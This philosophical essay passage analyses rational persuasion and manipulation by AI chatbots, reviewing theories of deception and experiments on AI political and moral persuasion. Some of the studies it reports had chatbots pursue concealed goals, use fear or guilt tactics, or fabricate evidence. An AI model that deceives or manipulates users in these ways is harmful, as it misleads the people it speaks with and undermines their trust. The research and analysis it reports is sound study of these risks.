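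This reply doesn't work for Daphne or Anna. Daphne gives Charles reasons to believe that the shop is open, and this is the same belief she manipulates him into. To keep the categories apart, we would have to deny that she meets the conditions. The second condition requires her to change his mind *only* by giving him reasons, and one might argue that she also does it by keeping quiet about what she saw. But every persuader leaves something out, and often including it would have made the listener less convinced. If silence always counted as a further means of persuasion, a doctor who warns a patient about smoking might fail the condition because she didn't mention how much some people enjoy it.

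So it seems better to accept the overlap. The four conditions describe what the persuader gives and how the listener responds, while the accounts of manipulation mostly concern the persuader's aims and methods, or whether the listener ends up with a faulty attitude. There is no obvious reason why one act couldn't fit both descriptions. If we accept this, we can no longer assume that rational persuasion is a respectable way to influence people, and medical ethicists who place it at the opposite end of a scale from coercion would need to say more about which cases they mean. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen argues more generally that we can't understand manipulation adequately in terms of rational persuasion, deception and coercion, or any combination of them that philosophers have proposed.

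### A fair share of the reasons

Someone who wants "rational persuasion" to remain a term of approval could add a fifth condition, that the persuader gives the listener a fair share of the reasons she knows. This would exclude Daphne, but a fair share is hard to define.

A fair share of the reasons can't be every reason the persuader knows, because people have limited time. Breakey accepts that someone with only a few minutes may spend them on the points she considers most important. A writer with a wide audience also can't address every reader's concerns. A fair share can't be an equal number of reasons for each side either. Someone who gave one argument for human-caused climate change and one against it would make the evidence look far more balanced than it is, as the experiment with the petition suggests.

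A better proposal is that the reasons the persuader gives should support the conclusion about as strongly as everything she knows does. If H is the conclusion, G is what she tells the listener, and K is everything relevant that she knows, including G, then

$$P(H \mid G) \approx P(H \mid K)$$

For Daphne these are 90 and 8 per cent, so she fails badly. The climate expert who confidently takes a sceptic through the evidence on both sides passes. So does a doctor who leaves out details that wouldn't change the picture.

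But the formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. Suppose Anna's arguments bring Bob's odds that her position is right to 4 to 1, and the facts about fetal development would have a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for him. Hearing them would return him to even odds. Anna thinks the correct ratio is 1, so by her standards leaving them out changes nothing. She has given Bob a fair share if we use her probabilities, but not if we use his.

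Breakey's view that Bob should decide for himself favours using Bob's judgement of which facts matter. But then a scientist might have to discuss any true fact that her listener wrongly finds impressive, including facts conspiracy theorists like to cite. Breakey replies that people should expect a scientist to stick to scientific evidence, just as they expect lawyers and salespeople to argue for one side. This seems right, although expectations are often unclear. For example, a patient may expect a doctor both to recommend a treatment and to mention anything that might matter to their decision.

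Politicians are also a borderline case. Breakey includes them among the advocates whom people expect to present one side, but that expectation may not excuse Mills's politician. Voters who expect him to leave out his opponents' arguments may not expect him to conceal the parts of his own programme that they would dislike.

Instead of requiring a fair share, it may be more practical to forbid persuaders from withholding something *because* it might change the listener's mind, unless the listener has good reason to expect the omission. This rule forbids what Daphne and Anna do but allows the speaker who runs out of time. Its main disadvantage is that it depends on the persuader's motive, which is often hard to know and which software may not have. It also wouldn't stop a climate sceptic who had never looked at the evidence on the other side, since people can't withhold what they don't know.

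Neither rule would exclude all the troubling cases. Alice could give Bertha every reason on both sides and still intrude. The man who plans to lie could give you a fair share of the reasons on every subject he discusses, and Gorin would still say he was manipulating you.

A fair share of the reasons also does little for people who can't judge them. The dieter in Marin's example doesn't know enough statistics and epidemiology to assess studies, so more of them won't help. Marin, replying to Mitchell et al., therefore thinks we should consider the standing of the person being persuaded as well as the persuader's. Marin thinks people should suspend judgement and follow their doctor's advice when a question requires expertise they lack.

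Marin accepts Mitchell et al.'s argument but doubts that the reasons themselves cause most of the harm. Marin blames the online environment, where social media platforms encourage users to trust their own reasoning too much and overlook the skills they lack. Marin calls such an environment toxic and thinks that people who form opinions in it do so in the wrong way, even if the opinions are true.

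This explains well what goes wrong for the dieter, and it also helps with the case of the climate sceptic, whose readers mostly can't tell how weak the evidence is. But it doesn't explain the case of Daphne, who could mislead Charles just as well on a street corner. He has the skills he needs to work out whether a shop is open, and would have got the answer right if she had told him what she saw.

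## Whether an AI system can be the one who gives reasons

The fourth condition of rational persuasion requires the persuader to intend to change someone's mind by giving reasons. Daphne knew what she wanted Charles to believe, but when the chatbot cited a study to the voter, perhaps nobody wanted the voter to believe anything in particular about sugar taxes. In discussing the internet, Mitchell et al. avoid this problem by assuming that a person or organisation with the right intentions is behind each message. They leave open whether software without intentions, such as an algorithm that selects adverts, can wrongfully influence people by itself.

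We could look for the intention in the people who build or use the system, attribute it to the system in some functional sense, or stop requiring it.

### The people behind the system

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna assumes that AI systems have no mental states and treats them as a persuasive technology, like radio or television. On his account, the persuader is the technology's "purveyor", who uses it to give people reasons and intends those reasons to change their minds. This fits well when a health authority builds a chatbot to explain the benefits of a new vaccine, because the authority wants those benefits to convince people to get vaccinated.

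It works less well for the voter's chatbot. The company that built it may have no view about sugar taxes and doesn't know the conversation took place. McKenna suggests that a purveyor like this could still intend people to adopt *some* attitude on the basis of *some* reasons. But that intention seems too weak for persuasion. A librarian intends readers to form some beliefs on the basis of some of the books, but if a reader comes to favour sugar taxes, the librarian hasn't persuaded her to. The company also differs from a speaker addressing a crowd, who may not know who is listening but does know what she is arguing for.

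Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes an intermediate case, in which a political campaign uses a language model to write individual text messages to voters. The staff know what attitude they want voters to have but not what reasons each message gives. If the reasons are good, the campaign seems to have persuaded people, just as it would have if volunteers had chosen their own arguments. But the messages may also contain falsehoods that nobody on the staff knew about or intended. In that case there may be nobody who lied, unlike when a volunteer makes up a study.

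A user can also be the persuader, as when someone asks a chatbot for arguments to send to her brother and so uses it as a speechwriter. But the voter who asked whether sugar taxes work only wanted an answer. If persuasion requires a human who intends to persuade, then nobody persuaded the voter, even though the chatbot's answer changed the voter's mind. That conclusion is acceptable if the chatbot worked like an encyclopedia, but harder to accept if it kept answering the voter's objections until the voter gave in.

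### Intentions in a functional sense

Perhaps, then, the system itself has the intention. Philosophers disagree about this, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Some think language models have the right kind of causal and historical connections to the world to have beliefs or intentions. Others think the models learn only patterns in the form of language. The review suggests researchers can make progress without settling this, by examining how a system's behaviour depends on its training, rewards and instructions. It calls deception "strategic" if the system can produce true output but produces misleading output when given an incentive or instruction to do so.

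We could define an intention to persuade in the same way. Suppose a campaign instructs a chatbot to win support for the tax. When a voter shows no interest in obesity, the chatbot switches to tooth decay, and once the voter agrees, it stops arguing. Its behavior depends on what will change the voter's mind, which is much of what we mean when we say a human intends to persuade someone.

The fourth condition requires more than this, because the persuader must also intend the other person to be persuaded by the *reasons*. To test for that, we would need to see what the chatbot does when flattery would be more effective. If it switches to flattery, its goal is agreement by any means, but if it keeps to relevant facts even when they are failing to persuade, it comes much closer to meeting the condition.

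This test doesn't require deciding whether the chatbot is conscious, but it won't always give an answer. Tarsney points out that a system's behaviour as a whole may not fit any coherent set of goals, even though its statements consistently push people in one direction. We are also worse at interpreting AI systems than other people, because introspection and long experience with humans help us much less. Tarsney reported progress in finding out what models believe but expected their desires and intentions to be harder to identify. Thormann (2026) has since proposed an account of strategic deception meant to help researchers who study models' internal mechanisms.

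The functional approach may also give the same answer about the voter as before. If the chatbot would have reported the opposite finding just as readily, it did not have the goal, even in a functional sense, of making the voter favour the tax, so it was closer to informing than persuading.

### Dropping the intention

*Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines persuasion via trust without requiring an intention. On this definition, one party persuades another of a claim by uttering it if the other believes the claim because of the utterance. The chatbot meets this definition if producing a sentence counts as uttering it. Galley's speaker who mentions in passing why the sun rises in the east also meets it, although most people wouldn't call that persuading.

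If we drop only the fourth condition, none of the three views of reasons excludes machines. A chatbot can make a fact known or supply a premise. On the mental-state view, reasons are beliefs and experiences, but the listener must have them, so it doesn't matter that machines may not. A voter who reads a true finding on a screen can form the same belief whether a person or a program wrote the text. Only the rule that speakers can share no mental states but their own, which excluded the press officer, would also exclude machines. The mental-state view does imply that nobody can rationally *persuade* a machine that has no mental states.

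In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2022) makes a similar point about manipulation. He distinguishes being manipulated from someone manipulating you, and holds that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg with no intentions, whatever was wrong with the way Othello came to suspect Desdemona would still be wrong. But if Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, Klenk says, he would not have been manipulated. So we need to know why such a cyborg would be more like a human Iago than like a dream.

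### Klenk on carelessness about reasons

Klenk's account of what manipulators do suggests an answer. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, someone aims to manipulate you if and only if:

1. they aim to get you to do, think or feel something by some method; and
2. they disregard whether the method reveals any reasons you may have to do, think or feel it.

The manipulator might use good reasons, but would have used the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan very carefully and are careless only about revealing reasons.

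The definition mentions aims, but Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that we can replace the aim with a function. For example, a video site's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching. If it picks videos because they do that, and not because they reveal reasons to watch them, its influence is manipulative whatever its designers intended. Functions also distinguish the cyborg from the dream, because the cyborg's remarks have the function of making Othello jealous and a dream has no such function.

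So two chatbots could give the voter the same true finding and only one of them be manipulative. One chooses the finding because it bears on whether the tax works, while the manipulative one chooses it because people with the voter's profile tend to agree after reading it. The transcripts could be identical, so we would have to find out why each system chose the finding.

Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing the system's output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference. But this test would miss an indifferent system when the most effective message is also the most informative. A better test would vary which message is most effective. If the second chatbot would drop the finding as soon as a catchy slogan won more agreement, the finding's relevance didn't explain why the chatbot used it.

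The main worry about Klenk's account is that it covers too much. Parents who get small children to do things without explaining why count as manipulators, and so do many sellers. Klenk accepts this, because on this account manipulation isn't always wrong. A more serious risk, which Klenk also raises, is that all generative AI might count as manipulative, in which case the account couldn't separate good uses from bad ones. But chatbots don't seem to be manipulative merely because companies train them to make money rather than to reveal reasons. Profit may explain why a company trained its chatbot to give well-supported answers, but the support explains why the chatbot gives one answer and not another. The second explanation seems to be the one that matters, just as we don't call a textbook manipulative merely because its publisher wanted to sell it.

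### Tarsney on what people would believe with more information

Tarsney ignores the origin of a statement and looks at its effects. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" with respect to a question if she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think. An AI system's statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions. It is manipulative if it does the same to her choices. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_0$ be her confidence before the statement, $p_1$ her confidence after it, and $q$ the confidence she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

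$$|p_1 - q| > |p_0 - q|$$

The invented study raised the voter's confidence that the tax works from 0.40 to 0.75. Suppose the voter would settle on 0.80 after seeing all the real evidence. The gap between the voter's confidence and that figure then shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, so if other people react similarly, the statement isn't deceptive about whether the tax works. But it is deceptive about whether there was such a finding, because the voter's confidence in that rose from 0.2 to 0.9, and a proper search would have brought it close to zero. If the real evidence would have lowered the voter's confidence that the tax works to 0.30, the statement is deceptive on both questions.

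The standard is what the listener would endorse, not what is true or good for her. Otherwise, Tarsney argues, a system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to give people the rational belief that vaccines are safe. The standard fits Breakey's view that Bob should judge for himself which facts matter.

However, the test can miss cases where a system withholds information that isn't public. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. Suppose a drug company's chatbot has access to unpublished trials that went badly and tells patients only about the published ones. Its statements may bring patients closer to what they would believe after reading everything public, so it passes the test, even though it does to them what Daphne did to Charles. We could fix this by also counting whatever information the system itself has as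 available.

Tarsney also deliberately focuses on outcomes and not on how people reach them. The test allows flattery that moves someone towards a choice she would endorse on reflection. It may therefore be a sensible basis for regulation, but it can't establish whether anyone was *rationally* persuaded. Klenk's account is more useful for that because its criterion is whether reasons explain the choice of method. But a listener may ignore the reasons and agree because of something else, so the third condition is still necessary.

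### Standing behind a reason

Giving a reason may involve more than making it available. On the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment and becomes answerable for the claim. Others keep track of what she has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses this idea to explain what is wrong with overclaiming. If someone presents weak evidence as settled, readers may use it as a premise in further reasoning, and nobody ever holds the speaker to account for the results.

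In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models undertake no commitments, however capable they are. Undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your entitlements, so no test of a model's abilities could show that it has commitments. People decide whether a model's output counts as a reason, and they are accountable for using it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position in such a practice.

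*The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that a model breaks a rule of assertion if it states that a meeting is at three without having access to a calendar, because in making the assertion it presents itself as being in a position to know. Fenoglio, by contrast, holds that the rule doesn't apply to the model.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how models understand the rule using G. E. Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that asserting something means vouching for one's belief in it. They asked 12 models whether sentences of this kind made sense. When the speaker was only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet, rather than asserting it, the share of these sentences that the models accepted rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on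 and 40 with it off. For ordinary sentences, the rises were only 6 and 15 points. This suggests that most of the models distinguished asserting from reading aloud.

But the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. When asked what someone who disbelieves her own evidence could say, they had her assert only what she believed, but when asked who might utter Moore's sentence, they included her. Their written reasoning often applied a remembered rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. This doesn't settle whether models make assertions, since someone can know the rules of chess without playing, and can play without being able to explain the rules.

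If a colleague keeps inventing studies, people stop trusting her and she may lose her job. If a chatbot does this, people may stop trusting it too, but the company bears the loss. Fenoglio therefore seems right that the chatbot isn't answerable in the way a colleague is. The company may be answerable. Tarsney notes that we might hold developers legally responsible for a model's slanders, though a prominent enough disclaimer might protect them. Such a disclaimer works much like a speaker's "don't take my word for it".

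Whether a reason needs a speaker who is committed to it depends on whether the listener can check it. If a voter can read the study a chatbot cites or follow the steps of its argument, it matters little that the chatbot has no commitments. But a voter who relies on the chatbot's word needs other grounds for trusting it, such as its track record or a company that accepts responsibility for what it says.

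### McKenna on arguers for hire

Whether AI persuasion makes people less rational is a separate question from who the persuader is. McKenna mostly rejects the worry that it does for systems that offer real arguments on behalf of well-meaning purveyors. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments from a chatbot is responding to new evidence. AI systems make errors, but people also lie and make mistakes, and McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI less. The alternatives aren't obviously more rational either, since few people can work out most questions alone, and talking to a badly informed friend may be worse than talking to a chatbot.

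McKenna is less sure about an argument based on John Stuart Mill's claim that people understand a view only if they know the case against it. The argument is that if AI systems summarise everything for us, eventually nobody might understand the reasons behind society's opinions. McKenna takes this possibility seriously but finds it hard to see what steps would lead people to stop examining things for themselves.

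The argument McKenna finds more convincing compares AI systems to the Sophists, the paid teachers of argument in ancient Greece. Human persuaders usually have a stake in what they argue, because they believe it or at least need to look as if they do. A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, that it is fine. People have long argued for hire, but they were slow and expensive. Now a few companies can produce huge numbers of arguments, and McKenna worries that they could determine which ones the public hears. Rules requiring chatbots to be used fairly might not help much, because people who disagree about a vaccine will also disagree about whether a chatbot is promoting it fairly.

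This argument also gives individual listeners more to worry about than McKenna allows. If a chatbot can produce a persuasive case for either side on request, the fact that it has produced one for the sugar tax is hardly evidence that the tax works. The facts in the case may still be evidence, but a listener has to take into account how the chatbot selected them, as with the climate sceptic's list.

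## What experiments show about how AI persuades

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, researchers assign a chatbot a conclusion, have it talk to someone for a few minutes, and measure how far that person's opinion moves. The chatbot can't drop the conclusion even if the other person makes a good point. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, the researchers' prompt allows the AI to lie and forbids it to change the answer it is arguing for. Other researchers use less objectionable instructions, but we still can't tell from a change of opinion whether the persuasion was rational. The answer depends partly on how the researchers define rational persuasion, and their definitions fit different views of what a reason is.

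### How evaluators define rational persuasion

The definition of rational persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* mentions relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and add that the persuader's goals must be transparent, the target must be able to deliberate reflectively, and the evidence must withstand the target's scrutiny. Manipulation, by contrast, bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

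The words "relevant facts" suggest the fact view. "Sound reasons" could also fit a proposition view that counts only true premises, since logicians call an argument sound only if its premises are true. But the requirement about scrutiny doesn't depend on truth, because a false claim can withstand the scrutiny of someone who has no way to check it. The voter with the invented study thought the matter over and found nothing wrong. The study therefore meets the scrutiny requirement but not the one about facts, so the two have to be applied separately.

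The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as influencing people with honest and rational arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. A speaker can be honest, and a listener can authentically endorse a belief, even when the argument's premises are false. The doctor who honestly blamed her patient's ulcer on stress would therefore count as persuading rationally. This description fits the proposition view best, because on the fact view an honest argument from a false premise may give the listener no reason. A defender of the mental-state view could also accept it.

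According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* quotes an earlier draft that also required the technique to appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The word "informed" is closer to the view that reasons are facts, since a voter who relies on an invented study is badly informed, however carefully they reason. But the ban would not cover an invented study that neither caused nor was likely to cause significant harm.

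### Persuasion by information

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published experiments in which GPT-4 argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. When one participant said that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the World Trade Center, the chatbot replied that steel doesn't have to melt to fail, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,190 people took part, and three turns of conversation lowered their belief in the theories by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The effect was still there two months later.

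This looks like rational persuasion on almost any definition. A 2025 follow-up by Boissin and colleagues suggests that the persuasion doesn't depend on special trust in machines. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the dialogues worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human. But some of the same researchers have since used chatbots to persuade people to *adopt* conspiracy beliefs, so the method's success doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

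Two large studies from 2025 suggest that information also accounts for much of AI's persuasive effect in politics. Lin and colleagues ran experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, these experiments found that chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

The larger study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political stances, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

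The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or simply being as persuasive as possible. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

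Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions. However, they randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot clearer or more confident.

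*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of the amount of information directly. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

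The researchers then limited an AI's replies to roughly human length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims in particular made the difference, because slower and shorter replies also gave people more time to think of objections.

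### Whether the claims were true

For the 2025 study, a language model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts.

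The evidence mostly suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions in the study gives better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, which suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product of making so many claims.

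The 2026 study found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. With so few groups, this difference is weak evidence by itself. But participants also seemed unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

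How good or bad this is depends partly on what a reason is. On the fact view, inaccurate claims are not reasons, so we need to know how many claims were true and relevant. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Multiplying by the accuracy rates gives at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones with the information prompt, and fewer than 8 accurate and 3 inaccurate ones without it. So the information prompt led the chatbot to make about twice as many accurate claims, but also far more inaccurate ones. The share of accurate claims also matters, because Mitchell et al. require a rational persuader to change someone's mind *only* by giving reasons. If even one of the nine inaccurate claims helped change the person's mind, the conversation fails this condition.

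The fact-checking also doesn't quite measure whether the AI gave reasons as the fact view defines them. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, which is lenient. They didn't score relevance, so a true statement with no bearing on the policy would count the same as strong evidence.

The results fit the proposition view but don't favour it over the other two. On the proposition view, a false claim is a reason if it would support the policy if true, and persuasion increased with the number of premises people heard, whether or not they were true. But on all three views, a false claim that people can't check may persuade them as much as a true one. The experiments measure what persuades people, while the fact view is mainly about what counts in favour of something.

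On the mental-state view, what matters is whether people reasoned well from what they came to believe. Someone who hears two dozen apparently relevant claims for a policy and ends up ten points more favourable may be reasoning well, even if a third of the claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations of why more claims persuade people more. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters most to a particular person, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases people are responding to the claims themselves, but in the third they might hardly take in any of them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

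How long the effects last provides a little evidence about whether the AI simply overwhelmed people. Psychologists have found that attitudes people form without much thought tend to fade faster. When the researchers asked participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect didn't fade proportionally faster than the humans', though one might have expected it to if people had simply been overwhelmed. But so little of either effect remained that I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

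### When people know what the chatbot is for

The prompt that produced these information-rich conversations also told the chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so even a perfectly accurate conversation of this kind would not meet it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested how much the secrecy matters. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used the same prompt to argue for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in a group that received no warning, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI. The label probably made no difference because almost everyone already knew this. A third group saw the label and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for,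 and that it would not admit this during the conversation. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

The drop could be rational. A reader who knows that a climate sceptic has searched for favourable evidence should give that evidence less weight, and the same goes for a reader who knows that a chatbot is arguing for an assigned conclusion. People in the third group also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and they weren't significantly angrier than people who saw only the label. But they may instead have resisted being told what to think, or disliked the instruction to conceal the goal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the warning disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together.

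Breakey's "sunlight test" is whether a method would still work if the listener knew about it. Here about half of the effect remained when listeners knew about the method. That half is the better candidate for rational persuasion, although people who know that a case is one-sided still don't know what it leaves out.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro after the researchers told it to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

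The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. In the policy conversations, at least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it didn't. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions about policy, and both were more effective than the cards.

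Results were more mixed in the other tasks, where more manipulative tactics sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them. In the health task, it was better at reversing them, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them.

Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less when chatbots appealed to fear or guilt, and more when chatbots disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them. A chatbot might also appeal to guilt because the conversation is already going badly.

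The policy results don't show whether people were persuaded mainly by the reasons, or how effective rational persuasion would have been, because no group in the study received a balanced case from a chatbot with an open goal. The eight tactics don't include making up evidence, although the researchers' definition of manipulation covers misrepresenting information. A chatbot that calmly cited ten invented studies could therefore get a perfect score. Conversely, an appeal to fear can be a good reason if the danger is real.

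*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 15 manipulation strategies, but another AI plays the user, so the scores can't show how people would respond.

### Following advice without its reasons

None of these studies shows whether people changed their minds because of the reasons they heard. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to find out by changing the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same.

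In one of the study's dilemmas, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then discovers that they could get $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a scale from −50 (take the better offer) to 50 (keep the promise). They then talked to GPT-4o, presented as an assistant called AdviceAI, which recommended taking the better offer. It gave some of the 663 participants sensible reasons, such as what the extra money could pay for. Others got no new reasons, only another description of the situation. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

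Sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the recommendation alone did. Across these two groups, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the assistant as long as its advice seems good enough.

If they are right, much of this persuasion fails Mitchell et al.'s third condition, that people change their minds because they recognise the reasons they were given. One could reply that a good adviser's recommendation is itself a reason, but many philosophers are wary of treating it as one in moral matters. Landes and colleagues point out that there is something odd about believing that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend says so.

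The conclusion has two problems, however. The version without new reasons still mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. People already knew about the offer, but the reminder may have given it more weight. And the sensible reasons may have added little because the dilemma is so simple, whereas a chatbot discussing tax policy can tell people much more that they don't know.

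The other problem is that neither the laptop experiment nor an earlier one in the same paper tested bare recommendations from an adviser that had been talking nonsense. In the earlier experiment, 490 people first saw AdviceAI give either useful advice or nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. This made no significant difference to how far its later advice moved them, but that advice always came with sensible reasons. In the laptop experiment, everyone had seen AdviceAI give useful advice. So perhaps people follow good reasons from a bad adviser and bare recommendations from a good one, which would be fairly sensible.

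### An audit of ten claims

In this invented example, a chatbot makes ten claims to persuade a voter that a sugar tax would reduce child obesity. The voter believes all ten but relies on only some of them. The last column contains information that the experiments don't collect.

| Claim | True? | Would it support the conclusion if true? | Did the voter rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A study found that child obesity fell in a city with a tax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
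| 2. Drinks companies there used less sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Sales of sugary drinks there fell | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Children there got much of their sugar from drinks | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. A newspaper reported the study in claim 1 | Yes | Yes, but it adds nothing to claim 1 | Yes |
| 6. The tax would start on a Monday | Yes | No | No |
| 7. The tax's sponsor once rowed in the Olympics | Yes | No | Yes |
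| 8. A study in a second city found the same fall | No, invented | Yes | Yes |
| 9. A trial found that taxes get children to drink more water | No, invented | Yes | No |
| 10. An old textbook's figure for how much sugar children drink | No, an honest error | Yes | Yes |

A fact-checker would give this conversation 70 per cent for accuracy. On the fact view, the chatbot gave five reasons, claims 1 to 5, though claim 5 adds no further support. On the proposition view, it gave eight, because claims 8 to 10 would also support the conclusion if they were true. On the mental-state view, the voter's belief rests on six reasons, one for each "yes" in the last column, including a bad one about rowing.

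The conversation is not rational persuasion on Mitchell et al.'s account, because the chatbot did not change the voter's mind *only* by giving reasons. The voter recognised some real reasons (claims 1, 2 and 5) but was also persuaded by claims 7, 8 and 10, which on the fact view are not reasons for the conclusion. An accuracy score does not measure which claims persuaded the voter. It would still be 70 per cent if the voter had relied only on claims 1 to 4.

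We can also ask how confident the voter should be. Suppose the voter starts at 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3, and that claims 1 to 4 and 8 to 10 are independent and each 1.5 times as likely if the tax would work. Someone who accepted all of them should reach odds of

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1.5^7 \approx 11.4$$

or about 92 per cent. Without the three false claims, the odds would be

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1.5^4 \approx 3.4$$

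or about 77 per cent. So the falsehoods are responsible for 15 percentage points of the voter's confidence.

Now suppose the chatbot left out a large study that found no fall in obesity, a result one-fifth as likely if the tax would work as if it would not. Adding this study to the four true claims reduces the odds to about 0.68, a probability of about 40 per cent, which is where the voter started. In this example, the omission misleads the voter more than the three falsehoods do. A chatbot that made only claims 1 to 4 would get a perfect accuracy score and still leave the voter far too confident that the tax would work.

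None of these experiments measures omissions of this kind. To measure them, researchers would have to decide what a well-informed persuader should have mentioned, which is much harder than checking what the chatbot did say. They could start by having fact-checkers list the strongest evidence against each stance and record how often the chatbot mentions it.

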